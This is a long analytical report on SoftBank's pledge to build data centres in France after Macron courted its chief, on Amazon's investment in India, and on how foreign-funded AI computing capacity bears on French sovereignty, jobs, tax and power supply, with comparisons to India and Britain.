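Sources disagree about the date of the dinner. The English transcript, *President Macron and SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son Deliver Joint Statement in Paris*, quotes Macron as saying "We met beginning of April 1st in Japan". The Élysée's French version reads "tout d'abord en début avril" (first of all, in early April), so "1st" probably meant "first of all". Macron's visit ended on 2 April, so the dinner must have taken place on 1 or 2 April. Leodex's *SoftBank pledges €75 billion for Europe's largest AI facility in France* puts the meeting in Tokyo on 11 May, which contradicts both men. That may be the day the talks became public.

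The two accounts also differ on who raised the capacity. AI Magazine's *Why Leaders Like Modi & Macron Are Bidding for AI Investment* (2026) reports that Macron committed to finding 3 GW of power instead of the 2 GW he had first suggested. Son said the 2 GW was his own offer and did not mention a promise of 3 GW. The accounts can be partly reconciled, because Son decided how much SoftBank would try to build and the French state decided how much land and power it could offer. Together they found sites for about 3 GW, more than Son had first offered to use.

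The increase to 5 GW was Son's idea. In the Élysée's French text, Macron says that "we" wanted to reach five, but in the English transcript he tells Son "you want to go to five". Macron was speaking English at that point, so the English version is better evidence, and it matches Son's account.

At one stage Son floated a plan of up to $100 billion, according to Berthelot, but SoftBank announced one worth about $87 billion. At the announced plan's average cost per gigawatt, $100 billion would pay for about 5.7 GW, close to the 6 GW of sites that Son said SoftBank had secured or was evaluating. He may therefore have cut the plan slightly before announcing it, or he may just have used a round number in the talks.

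### How much credit does Macron deserve?

Berthelot reported that Son was used to company leaders asking him for money, but a direct request from a head of state intrigued him, and he began to study the idea seriously. Son told La Tribune that SoftBank had until then invested mainly in the United States, Japan and the rest of Asia, but that Macron's personal commitment had impressed him. Lescure, the economy minister, called the plan the group's first investment of this kind in Europe.

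The timing also supports the view that Macron's diplomacy mattered. France already had its electricity surplus, but SoftBank announced no data centres there until Macron asked. If the surplus alone had been enough to attract Son, he could have made the pledge earlier.

However, SoftBank had also only recently become interested in building on this scale. It had announced its Ohio plan only in March, a few weeks before the dinner, and was already involved in a 5 GW project in the United Arab Emirates, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. A company expanding this fast would probably have looked at Europe soon, and France would have been a strong candidate because few European countries have as much spare power.

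Son's public praise of Macron is also weak evidence, because he gave it while his company needed permits, land and grid connections from Macron's government. When La Tribune Dimanche asked him why he had picked France, he said the country's energy exports were the decisive reason, Reuters reported. Macron himself credited available energy and the work by local authorities and RTE to prepare sites.

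Much of what Macron had to offer existed before the dinner, including the state's list of prepared sites. The law on fast-track status was already going through Parliament. EDF opened its call for Bouchain about three weeks after the dinner, but other developers could apply, and nobody has shown that it did so for SoftBank.

Macron probably helped most by bringing Son to sites that France already wanted to fill, and then having officials work on the project for two months. Such help can matter a great deal to a company that has never built a data centre in the country, because it would otherwise have to work out which mayors, grid engineers and state companies to talk to.

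Macron also set the deadline for the announcement, the 1 June summit. That is why SoftBank announced the plan so early, and partly why it had signed so little by then. The deadline has done less to speed up construction, since Bosquel still has to go through the same consultation as any other large project.

Heads of state may also find Son unusually easy to persuade. *Tech's biggest bull was in despair*, published in The Currency, noted that Macron was the fourth world leader to host him publicly in two years. Son promised Donald Trump $50 billion of American investment at Trump Tower in December 2016, then $100 billion at Mar-a-Lago in December 2024. He signed his Saudi solar memorandum with the crown prince beside him, but it came to nothing. Macron's success with Son therefore doesn't show that the same approach would work on a more cautious chief executive.

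Without the dinner, SoftBank might still have built data centres in Europe, perhaps including some in France, but a May 2026 announcement of 5 GW in France would have been much less likely.

### What could Modi's meeting with Jassy have changed?

Amazon had already pledged $35 billion of its $48 billion in December 2025, so the June meeting can explain at most the other $13 billion.

It may not explain even that. Reuters dated the New Delhi meeting to Thursday, 25 June. Paris Guardian's *Global CEOs are lining up to write cheques for India* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, says Amazon announced the money on a Wednesday and quotes Jassy saying "we just announced today". If both dates are right, Amazon announced the new total the day before Jassy met Modi. AI Magazine reports that Modi thanked Jassy for the investment, which fits this order of events but doesn't prove it.

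Even if the meeting and the announcement happened on the same day, Amazon could hardly have planned $13 billion of data centres in between. Modi could have influenced the plan through earlier contacts, but neither man has described a negotiation like the one between Macron and Son, with an opening offer, a deadline and then a larger offer.

Jassy gave business reasons in the remarks ANI quoted. He talked about customers, sellers, developers and start-ups, and said it was "still early days" for what Amazon could build in India. ANI attributed the increase mainly to growing demand in the digital economy.

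Amazon's worldwide spending supports the same conclusion. Its capital spending averaged nearly $90 billion a year from 2023 to 2025 and should reach $220 billion in 2026, about two and a half times as much. AWS's spending in India would rise by about the same factor, from roughly $1.6 billion a year to $4.2 billion. The comparison is approximate because the Indian figures are partly estimates. But if Amazon had increased spending everywhere in the same proportion, its Indian budget would have risen by about this much without Modi's help.

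Amazon made a similar announcement in June 2023, when it presented its $26 billion total for India after Jassy met Modi in Washington. Only about a quarter of that sum was new, much as in June 2026, so both times Modi could celebrate a far larger number than Amazon had just added.

Amazon has also invested in India when its relations with the government were cool. Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, visited in January 2020 and did not get a meeting with Modi. When Bezos pledged $1 billion, the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said that Amazon was not doing India a great favour. Amazon invested anyway, and its later pledges were far larger.

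Other companies were also making large pledges to India. Earlier in June, the Australian data-centre company AirTrunk had announced $30 billion for 5 GW by 2030, and Canada's public pension investor had committed up to ₹70 billion (about $740 million) with the Indian operator CtrlS, according to Paris Guardian. The articles that credit Modi with Amazon's pledge generally leave these out. *Silicon Valley Bets Billions on India*, in the Indian news magazine Open, gives reasons to invest in India that apply to most American technology companies. India is cheap to operate in and has a large, young, English-speaking population, and tension between the United States and China makes it more valuable as an alternative. Indian states also compete with incentives. Andhra Pradesh gave Google heavily discounted land and agreed to refund the state's share of sales tax.

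Modi's government may have helped more through policy than through the meeting. AI Magazine reports that the long-term tax exemption had recently come up in talks with Jassy. Six weeks after the meeting, the lower house passed the amendment that loosened the exemption's conditions. Jassy may have asked Modi for something similar, in which case the meeting affected Indian tax law more than Amazon's budget, although Nasscom was already lobbying for easier terms.

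### The meetings in Delhi and Évian

The dinner and the Jassy meeting were part of a longer effort to court technology executives. In February Modi hosted the five-day India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It was the fourth in a series of global AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the first in the global South, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026).

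Modi held seven bilateral meetings and a round table with the heads of 16 AI start-ups on the sidelines of the summit, according to Open's *India AI Summit 2026* (2026). The Next Web reported bilateral meetings with all 16, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It probably merged two sets of meetings, since Hassabis runs a division of Google, not a start-up.

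The headline on Nolan's article credited the summit with a $200 billion boost. Two Indian groups, Reliance and Adani, announced plans worth $210 billion between them that month. If the headline figure includes those plans, Indian companies account for most of it, and Modi's talks with foreign executives explain very little of it. The clearest result involving a foreign AI developer was OpenAI's agreement to rent capacity from Tata.

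Macron used the Delhi summit to promote France's strengths in technology, and met Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI development at Meta, according to Asianet Newsable's *Macron Concludes India Visit with Gratitude* (2026).

France held the presidency of the G7, and on 17 June Macron brought AI executives together with world leaders at a working lunch in Évian. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis came to the summit, as did Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI and the heads of three smaller developers, Cohere, Synthesia and Black Forest Labs. SoftBank had announced its French plan more than two weeks before, so the lunch can't have helped win it.

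The lunch could still help SoftBank find tenants, since most of the guests' companies rent much of their computing. A contract with OpenAI or Anthropic, which neither company has announced, would be better evidence of Macron's influence than the pledge, because the tenant would be committing its own money.

Modi came to France twice that month, on 13–14 and 16–18 June, for an Indian innovation event in Nice, the G7 and the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, according to his official website, narendramodi.in. India was the fair's AI partner country, and more than 80 Indian technology companies exhibited there. On 18 June Modi met Mensch, who expressed strong interest in working with Indian companies, according to Prokerala's *PM Modi meets top CEOs, highlights tremendous opportunities in India*, but no sum of money was attached.

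The July articles hardly mention that most of these meetings produced no large pledge. In 2025 Modi also met Lip-Bu Tan of Intel, which has announced nothing in India on Amazon's scale. Calculating a success rate would require a list of all the executives each leader courted, including those who declined. A reporter who starts from the biggest pledges and looks back for a meeting will nearly always find one, because leaders want to meet anyone about to invest billions.

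### Research on official visits and investment promotion

Economists have tried to avoid this problem by studying many countries at once. *Roll Out the Red Carpet and They Will Come* (Harding and Javorcik, 2011) examined national investment agencies, which try to attract foreign companies, using data on American companies' investment in 124 countries, by sector, from 1990 to 2004. Many agencies had chosen particular sectors to promote, at different times. The study compared investment in those sectors before and after promotion began, using each country's other sectors to account for general trends.

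Harding and Javorcik found that promoted sectors in developing countries received more than twice as much American investment as they otherwise would have, but they found no clear effect in rich countries. They argue that promotion helps most where foreign companies lack information and face a lot of red tape. But agencies may have chosen sectors that were about to grow anyway, which would make promotion look more effective than it was.

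The type of help that Harding and Javorcik describe seems more relevant to SoftBank than to Amazon, even though a simple reading of these results favours Modi because India is the developing country. Amazon had run data centres in India for ten years, so Modi had little to tell Jassy that AWS's own staff didn't know. SoftBank had never built a data centre in France. It needed to know where it could get a gigawatt of power and whom to ask for permission, and French officials could tell it.

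Later research on Europe is also more favourable to France. In *FDI inflows in Europe*, Crescenzi, Di Cataldo and Giua (2021) found that regional investment agencies attracted foreign companies, especially to less developed regions. Hauts-de-France is one of the poorer regions of mainland France, and its agency, Nord France Invest, promoted the SoftBank project.

Studies of leaders' own trips have mostly looked at trade. *State Visits and International Trade* (Nitsch, 2007) examined the foreign visits of French, German and American leaders from 1948 to 2003 and found that a visit was typically associated with 8 to 10% higher exports to the host country. The visits probably didn't cause all of this increase, because leaders tend to visit countries where their companies already expect to do more business, and companies save contracts for the leaders to sign.

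An effect of that size is useful but much smaller than the July articles suggest. For example, if Modi's attention had raised Amazon's AI and cloud budget by 10%, it would have added about $2 billion to the $21 billion. But that effect is an average, so a few successes could be much larger, and Son's decision may be one of them.

### When personal backing wasn't enough

Leaders' support has not saved projects that lost their commercial appeal. OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain, and paused it seven months later, largely because of electricity prices. Macron's public support did not keep Fluidstack in France either.

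France's advantage over Britain in these cases was cheaper and more plentiful power. Macron can offer that power, but he did not create the surplus, which comes from reactors that are mostly decades old. He can take more credit for the prepared sites and faster grid connections, which his governments introduced. Any developer can use them, with or without a personal relationship with him.

A personal relationship also helps only while both people stay in their jobs, and Macron leaves his in spring 2027. The economist Sylvain Bersinger told Energy Connects that the Rassemblement national often changes its mind, favouring technology one day and protectionism the next. If that party wins, Son may have to persuade a new president to support the project. A change of leader in India is less of a risk for Amazon, since it has invested there both with and without Modi's goodwill.

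## Does foreign-funded capacity give France control over its AI?

Foreign-funded data centres give France more control over where computing happens than over who uses it. SoftBank's data centres would be in France and run mostly on French electricity. But a Japanese company would own most of them, and the tenants, many of them probably American, would bring American-designed chips.

### Who objects?

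Cyrielle Chatelain, an Ecologist deputy, makes the most detailed criticism in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), the July report of a National Assembly inquiry chaired by Philippe Latombe, a centrist who has warned about digital dependence for years. Chatelain concluded that the government backs data centres without asking who will use them. Arnaud Saint-Martin, of the radical left, has made much the same criticism of the MGX campus at Fouju. Another critic of that project asked the government in the National Assembly when it would stop selling the country to foreign interests.

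Journalists have made the argument more bluntly. Kloetzli (2026), in *Data centers en France*, called the government's talk of sovereignty a smokescreen. Observatoire des multinationales' *Behind the data center boom in France* (2026) argued that American technology companies and the financial sector stand to gain most. Stanciuc wrote that Macron's pitch relied on "other people's billions", and RCR Wireless' *AI landlord* (2026) said France's real leverage was energy rather than data or technology.

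Some of the doubts come from people friendly to business. *Infrastructures numériques*, a report by the think tank Institut Montaigne, welcomed the 2025 pledges but said they could not guarantee strategic control, because AI depends on more than data centres. The economist Sylvain Bersinger worries more about whether Macron's policy will outlast his presidency. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral AI, told the inquiry that without a European alternative France would have to import models, along with the choices their American or Chinese developers had made.

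Few of these critics want France to build everything itself. Julien Nocetti, of the think tank IFRI, told Kloetzli that sovereignty means controlling one's dependencies, especially the most critical ones. Institut Choiseul (2025), another think tank, uses nearly the same definition. By that standard, foreign money is a problem only if it creates a dependence that France can't manage or escape.

### How much of the planned capacity is foreign?

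Kloetzli reports that non-European companies account for more than 90% of the grid power reserved for French data centres. The inquiry's own figures, from RTE, show a much lower share.

| Home of the developer | Reserved capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| France | 6.6 GW | 44% |
| Rest of the EU | 0.5 GW | 3% |
| United States | 4.2 GW | 28% |
| Elsewhere | 3.7 GW | 24% |

The 90% figure probably comes from misreading Chatelain's summary, according to which French or European *specialists* reserved only 9% of the power. The rest includes 5.3 GW reserved by French property developers, energy companies and investors. Non-European developers held a little over half of the total before SoftBank and others announced their plans at Choose France 2026.

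However, a developer's nationality is weak evidence of who will use the chips. French energy companies reserve power for sites they plan to pass on, and EDF has chosen SoftBank for its site at Bouchain. Digital Realty, an American data-centre company, told the inquiry that it earns 60% of its French revenue from non-European customers, including 45% from hyperscalers.

Chatelain expects hyperscalers to get the great majority of the new capacity, which is more than the evidence supports. They have reserved 13% of it. If they rented 45% of the rest, which is their share at Digital Realty, they would have about half. Their share of the largest AI sites could well be higher, since few other companies can sign contracts worth tens of billions of euros.

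### Who would control SoftBank's sites?

| Layer | Who would hold it | What the French state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Location | France | Apply its planning, environmental and emergency laws |
| Land | EDF at Bouchain, probably the port at Loon-Plage, unclear at Bosquel | Put conditions in the lease where a state body owns the land |
| Buildings | SoftBank, with Sesterce as minority partner at Bosquel | Screen some later sales to foreign buyers |
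| Operation | SoftBank, perhaps with Sesterce at Bosquel | Enforce security and environmental rules |
| Chips | The tenants, buying mostly from Nvidia | Very little, since Washington controls exports |
| Models and software | The tenants or their customers | Regulate their use, but not make a foreign developer supply them |
| Computing capacity | No customer named yet | Buy some of it, or negotiate a reserved share |

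Owning a data centre's building gives a company little control over the computing inside. DataOne, which is developing a data centre at Eybens, near Grenoble, provides the building, power and physical security, while its Emirati customer, Core42, provides the chips. DataOne's chief executive, Charles-Antoine Beyney, told the inquiry that he could suggest European users to Core42 but that Core42 decided. SoftBank's French budget also excludes the chips, so SoftBank would probably be in a similar position with its tenants.

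Even a European owner may rent its chips to an American company. Nebius, which is based in the Netherlands and is building at Béthune, signed a contract in March 2026 to supply Meta with up to $27 billion of computing from several sites. Nebius hasn't said whether Béthune is one of them.

The government's main reply is that location matters. Macron has presented data centres as a way to regain control over critical technology, according to Insurance Journal's *A Backlash Against Data Centers Is Spilling Into French Municipal Election Races* (2026). Édouard Geffray told the Assemblée nationale that hosting data in France makes it subject to European law. A witness at a 2021 Assemblée nationale hearing argued that France should not depend on a third party who could refuse access to data centres in a crisis.

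Geffray's point is weaker than it sounds, because the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already covers companies that offer services to people in Europe, wherever they keep the data. The EU's AI Act also covers foreign developers that sell in the EU. A French location mainly makes these laws easier to enforce, because inspectors can enter the building and a court can seize equipment. Chatelain accepts that location is necessary for control, but not that it is sufficient.

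### What could French law compel?

In a grave national emergency, France's Defence Code lets the government requisition goods and services, which could include a data centre and its chips. The government could then run open-weight models on that hardware, but it couldn't order an American developer to keep supplying a closed model or software updates from abroad.

In normal times, the state has less power over foreign owners. The law firm White & Case's briefing *Data centers and French sovereignty* (2026) says foreign-investment screening can cover data centres. But screening applies to acquisitions, and a foreign company that builds a new site isn't necessarily acquiring a French business. The rules would matter more if SoftBank later bought out Sesterce or sold a finished site.

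France therefore has the most influence before construction, while the developer still needs land, permits and a grid connection. According to White & Case, the energy minister can ask RTE to reserve capacity for projects with fast-track status. At Fouju, France used this influence to get part of the campus reserved for Mistral and to secure a partnership with the engineering school École polytechnique. Chatelain found no other binding commitment to European users there. SoftBank has not announced a reserved share at any of its sites.

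The National Assembly voted, at Latombe's initiative, to limit fast-track status for data centres to European companies, but a joint committee of the two houses removed the restriction. It would have made SoftBank ineligible.

### How could US law reach data in France?

Suppose a French engineering firm keeps its designs with an American cloud company that rents space at Bosquel. US prosecutors investigating a crime serve the cloud company with a warrant in the United States. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, the company must hand over data that it possesses or controls, even if the server is in France. Under the GDPR, however, a foreign court's order alone isn't sufficient grounds for sending personal data abroad. The company can ask an American judge to consider this conflict, but it may have to break one of the two laws. SoftBank wouldn't be involved, because a landlord normally can't read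 its tenants' data.

The Sénat has warned that such laws put French public data at risk when foreign companies host it. In June 2025 senators asked a Microsoft France executive who was under oath to guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without French consent. The executive could not, but said such a transfer had never happened. A warrant must also concern a particular investigation, although American intelligence agencies have separate, broader powers.

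Encryption helps less with AI than with storage. A customer can encrypt stored files and keep the key, but a model usually has to process questions and documents in readable form.

France already has a better safeguard than the location of data centres. SecNumCloud, a label from the national cybersecurity agency, requires protection against non-European law, and the state's cloud policy calls for it for particularly sensitive data. Providers with the label won 49.7% of central government's orders through the main public cloud contract in 2025. Other public bodies are much more exposed. At France Travail, the national employment agency, 83% of cloud spending that year went to three American suppliers.

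However, a label can't prevent every cut-off. Some French cloud services run on Microsoft or Google software and would eventually fail without updates. American companies also suspended the digital services of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, after Washington imposed sanctions on him. More data centres in France would not have prevented that, just as servers in India could not prevent Microsoft from suspending Nayara Energy's accounts.

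### How many jobs would France get?

Ophélie Coelho, a researcher who testified to the inquiry, accepted that data centres create value but said little of it goes to the European countries hosting them. Local politicians have similarly complained about jobs. Sofiane Milous, a candidate in Le Bourget's municipal elections, said the town had lost its old industry and that the new one "doesn't create jobs for residents".

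| Site or estimate | Power | Permanent jobs | Jobs per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, Bosquel | 1 GW | 400 | 400 |
| SoftBank, whole first phase | 3.1 GW | 900 | 290 |
| Estimate by a recruiter at Randstad | 100 MW | About 30 | 300 |
| Aluminium smelter, Dunkirk | About 450 MW | Roughly 700 | About 1,550 |

SoftBank's estimates are close to the recruiter's, so they look realistic. Aluminium production is one of the most electricity-intensive industries, yet the smelter supports about five times as many jobs per gigawatt as the data centres.

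The table may undercount contractors. Amazon estimates that every 1,000 square metres of its data centres supports about 2.5 jobs for its own staff and 4.8 for contractors. If SoftBank counted only its own staff and needed contractors in the same proportion, the first phase would support about 2,600 jobs, or 850 per gigawatt.

France Datacenter's *Plaidoyer pour un numérique utile, responsable et ancré dans les territoires* (2026), an industry lobby group's appeal to local politicians, attributes far more jobs to data centres, over 50,000 in 2025. Like Amazon's job figures for India, this total includes indirect and induced jobs. It covers all of France's existing sites, so it doesn't show how many jobs another gigawatt would add.

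Construction employs more people, but only for a few years. Digital Realty expected 400 to 450 workers to spend two years on a building in Marseille.

### Where would the rest of the money go?

Most of the equipment would be imported. At the prices of Nebius's French site and SoftBank's Ohio plan, computing equipment would make up roughly 55 to 65% of the cost of a fully equipped first phase. That share would grow, because tenants replace chips several times during the life of a building. Chatelain estimates that almost none of the chips' value comes from France.

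French electricity suppliers would earn more, but Mensch told the inquiry that power makes up only about 10% of the cost of producing an AI model's output. Most of the value lies in selling that output, and when an American cloud company sells it from a data centre in France, most of the profit leaves Europe.

SoftBank's project companies would pay French corporate tax, though perhaps not much at first. In the earlier financing example for the first phase, the sites earned about €4.1 billion a year after running costs. Spreading the €45 billion cost over 20 years would reduce their taxable profit by €2.25 billion a year. French rules generally limit interest deductions to 30% of operating earnings, or about €1.2 billion here. Subtracting both deductions leaves a little over €0.6 billion, and taxing that at 25% would raise roughly €150 million a year, or €50 million per gigawatt. The companies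 would also pay local property taxes.

The tax that tenants will pay is harder to predict because it depends on where they book their profits. France created a digital services tax partly because large foreign technology companies paid so little corporate tax. But according to a summary of the inquiry's findings given to the Assemblée nationale, non-European cloud operators such as Digital Realty fall outside it. Extending the tax to cloud services would raise money from American tenants without driving away the landlord, although the tenants might pass the cost on to French customers.

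### Would data centres take power from other industries?

RTE gives the government some support on electricity. It doesn't expect a national conflict between data centres and the switch to electric cars, heating and factories. It assumes that only 30 to 60% of the projects with a connection secured before 2030 will go ahead, and that data centres will be using about a fifth of their installed capacity by then. On those assumptions, data centres would add 6 to 10 TWh to annual demand by 2030, well below France's net exports.

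A data centre that joins RTE's queue early can use up the spare local grid capacity that a factory would need a year later. The inquiry found such conflicts in several areas, including Valenciennes and Maubeuge, near SoftBank's site at Bouchain.

The state has no good way to choose between factories and data centres. Under a 2023 law, prefects can reorder the queue for grid connections where the wait exceeds five years, but only among industrial projects, so they can't move a steelworks ahead of a data centre. That power expires in spring 2027. RTE has proposed connecting whichever project is ready first. Chatelain fears that this would favour hyperscalers, which have the money to get ready quickly. RTE's proposal would also remove speculative projects, so a factory with finance and permits might do better than it does now.

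### Would the effort do more good elsewhere?

SoftBank's €45 billion isn't public money, so France can't redirect it to universities or start-ups, but the government can redirect its own purchasing, land, grid connections and officials' time. The data-centre task force helps 57 companies, of which 21 are French and 29 come from outside the EU. Chatelain found that the task force gives no priority to projects for European users.

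Chatelain would put much more effort into software. French government bodies spend about €1.5 billion a year on software from non-European suppliers, and the inquiry estimated that they could already replace €1 billion of it. It also cited an estimate, from a study for the European Commission, that 10% more contributions to open-source software would raise the EU's GDP by 0.4 to 0.6%. That seems very high for such a small change, and countries with more programmers may grow faster for other reasons. But replacing software that the state already buys would give France control more directly than hosting another company's chips.

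SoftBank has promised little research support for a plan of this size. It said it would support regional research through partnerships with universities and engineering schools, but gave no budget and offered no free computing time. The €10 million fund at Bosquel would not pay for much research.

Supporters of large data centres reply that software and research need computing too. Doan, Levy and Storchan (2025) argued in *Financer les infrastructures pour une IA européenne compétitive* that Europe would come to depend on the United States and China without massive investment in AI infrastructure. Lecaussin (2026) complained in *Pendant que la France disserte à l’infini sur la « souveraineté numérique »* that France was still debating sovereignty while Google committed at least €13 billion to Finland over two years. In a Bloomberg article republished by Energy Connects, Clara Chappaz, France's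 AI envoy, traced the country's 2018 AI strategy to Macron's intuition that France "had everything", and listed mathematicians, nuclear power and start-ups. This suggests that the government sees no conflict between building data centres and supporting software and research.

Mistral, France's leading AI developer, shows how small French demand still is next to SoftBank's plan. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for a 44 MW data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. SoftBank's first phase would be 70 times as large. Mistral chooses the models and customers at its own site, so France gets more control per megawatt there than at Bosquel, though the chips are still American. Mistral also plans to invest €1.2 billion in a data centre in Sweden, so even it doesn't think it needs to keep all its computing in France.

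Mistral's owners could also sell it. American funds own part of the company, and Saint-Martin has called it French only on paper. Chatelain wants the state to hold a "golden share", which would let it veto sales of strategic assets. Parliament would first have to change the law, which excludes companies founded after 2017 and those not listed on a stock exchange. The public investment bank Bpifrance would also have to raise its stake from 2% to 5%. A golden share would probably protect French control more cheaply than another large data centre, though it could put off some investors.

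The state can also help Mistral by buying from it. It plans to give a million public employees an assistant that uses Mistral's models. Procurement rules generally stop the state from favouring a supplier just for being French or European, but it can require protection from foreign law for sensitive work.

Orange, the French telecoms group, is trying to combine domestic control with foreign money. In July it signed an exclusivity agreement with Morrison, a New Zealand infrastructure investor, to create a data-centre company in which each would hold 50%. The partners plan to invest €3 billion and reach 400 MW, nearly ten times Orange's current capacity (Stan, 2026, *Orange and Morrison plan EUR 3bn French data centre venture*). Orange would contribute five existing data centres, and Morrison would provide equity for the expansion.

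The partners call this a "sovereign offering", and the term fits it better than it fits SoftBank's plan. Orange would share control, the French state owns a little under a quarter of Orange, and the partners want to serve Orange's business customers. But €3 billion for 400 MW is €7.5 billion per gigawatt, about what Data4 pays for buildings without computers. Someone would still have to buy the chips, which would cost around €10 billion at Nebius's prices. The venture may also never happen, because the exclusivity agreement commits the partners only to negotiating with each other.

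Orange's plan also shows a problem with Chatelain's most drastic proposal, a moratorium on data centres that don't serve sovereignty. The moratorium would cover projects by non-European developers, investment funds or property companies, and those meant for non-European users. Read literally, it could stop Morrison's investment as well as SoftBank's, and hold up the Fouju campus, where Mistral has a reserved share. A ban based on nationality would probably also face a legal challenge, because EU law protects investment from outside the Union and the EU's trade agreement with Japan covers investors.

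A condition on each project would be more precise. For example, the government could ask SoftBank to offer 5% of its first phase's capacity to French researchers and AI companies before anyone else. That would be 155 MW, more than three times the capacity of Mistral's site at Bruyères-le-Châtel. They would still need several billion euros for chips, so the state might have to help pay. The best time to ask is before SoftBank has its final leases and permits.

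## How do France and India compare with other countries seeking AI compute?

Analysts often call countries such as France and India "middle powers". In diplomacy, the term means a state with considerable influence but without a superpower's reach, and scholars disagree about which states qualify. Writers on AI mostly use it for countries outside the United States and China. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* applies it to much of Europe, Japan, India and Canada, among others. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an AI middle power hosts no frontier developer but has some say over how people use frontier models, because it is a large market or because other countries copy its rules.

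Schwab and colleagues include France in this definition only as a boundary case, because Mistral trains general-purpose models but, by outside estimates, uses too little compute to count as a frontier developer. France ranked first among the jurisdictions they scored on economic weight, defence, resources, diplomacy and AI governance. India qualifies mainly through its market, which is the second largest by users for both OpenAI and Anthropic and therefore hard for them to ignore. Its own AI developers are much smaller companies than Mistral.

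The two countries also differ in data-centre ownership. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes the activities of companies headquartered in a country from those that take place on its territory. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of the activities takes place in Switzerland. SoftBank's sites would be in France but foreign-owned. Reliance's data centres at Jamnagar would be in India and Indian-owned, though their chips would not be Indian.

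### France and India side by side

Estimates of operating capacity depend on what the researcher counts. The French environment agency ADEME found that France had 350 data centres with 2.6 GW of installed capacity in 2025, according to Baldassin, Urvoy-Keller and Lopez Pacheco (2026). The Indian government told Parliament in August 2026 that India had about 1.575 GW, up from 0.375 GW in 2020, according to News Arena's *India’s data centre capacity up four times as AI demand surges* (2026). KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) puts the Indian figure at 1.9 GW. All these totals include both AI and ordinary data centres.

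The table's figure for India's public compute is the size of the IndiaAI Mission's GPU pool in March, according to IANS's *India’s data centre capacity jumps 4-fold since 2020 to 1,500 MW*. The closest French equivalent is Jean Zay, a national supercomputer near Paris that researchers can use for free if they publish their results.

| | France | India | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating data centres | 2.6 GW | 1.6 GW | Baldassin and colleagues, for 2025; News Arena, August 2026 |
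| Announced capacity | About 10 GW | Over 10 GW | Chang, June 2026; Adani and AirTrunk alone, February and June 2026 |
| Electricity price | About €60 per MWh wholesale, before grid charges | Roughly €65 to €80 per MWh for large users, with grid charges | Approximate figures for 2025 and 2026 |
| Carbon dioxide per kWh | About 20 g | About 700 g | Approximate recent averages |
| Largest investors | SoftBank, Brookfield, MGX | Reliance, Adani, Amazon | Announcements from February 2025 to June 2026 |
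| Main incentives | Prepared sites, faster permits and grid connections | Tax exemption until 2047, help from states | Laws of May and August 2026 |
| Best-known AI developer | Mistral | Sarvam | December 2026 |
| Public compute | 1,456 H100 chips at Jean Zay, plus older ones | 38,231 GPUs at private operators | Extension opened in 2025; IANS, March 2026 |

The figures for announced capacity are the least reliable. KPMG expects India to add about 4.5 GW over five years, reaching 6.4 GW. The government uses a much higher projection, 13.56 GW of data-centre power demand by 2031–32, according to *India's Data Centre Capacity Soars 4x to 1,500 MW, Fueling AI Boom*. Grid planners have good reason to prepare for the higher figure, but investors probably shouldn't rely on it. RTE is similarly cautious about how many French projects will go ahead.

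France and India differ most in how much of the new capacity they could use themselves. France has about 38 watts of data-centre capacity per person and India about 1 watt. Indian banks, phone companies and shops could fill a good part of India's new capacity as they move more of their work online. France has much less unmet demand of this kind. The data centres that France's official statisticians identified used a total of 4.3 TWh in 2024, 31% more than in 2018, according to SDES's *La consommation d’électricité des data centers en 2024* (2026). SoftBank's first phase alone would use more than six times as much at full load, so it needs foreign customers or a very large rise in French use of AI.

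A difference of €10 per megawatt-hour in electricity prices is unlikely to decide where a company builds. At a 1 GW site running all year, it comes to about €88 million, while building and equipping the site would cost €33 billion to €43 billion at the rates used earlier for Nebius and Ohio. France's main advantage over India is that its power is steady and RTE can show that 95.2% of it was low-carbon in 2025, which helps a company with a climate target.

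Indian companies also own more of the planned data centres. Reliance and Adani together pledged $210 billion, nearly four times what Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledged for AI and cloud in India. In France, developers from outside Europe had already reserved a little over half of the grid power before SoftBank made its pledge. France has the stronger model developer, but both countries depend on American chips.

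India has a large lead in public compute, but its researchers and start-ups may not be using much of that compute. By August the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing, totalling about 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,231 GPUs running nonstop would deliver that in about ten days. The total probably excludes most of the computing time for the 20 models the government is also supporting, since training one large model can take millions of GPU-hours. Still, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) suggests that the operators don't expect Indian users to use all the capacity.

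### What have other countries offered and built?

**Britain** has more AI research and more offices of American technology companies than France, but its electricity is expensive and its grid is crowded. On 9 April 2026, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its project with Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale. OpenAI said it would proceed once regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

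Britain lost a prestigious customer but little capacity when OpenAI paused Stargate UK. OpenAI had said only that it would "explore" using up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK*. The only site the companies had named, Cobalt Park near Newcastle, had no construction under way and no planning application for the expansion. At the Abilene site's ratio of a little over 2 kW per chip, 31,000 GPUs would need about 65 MW, around 2% of SoftBank's first phase in France.

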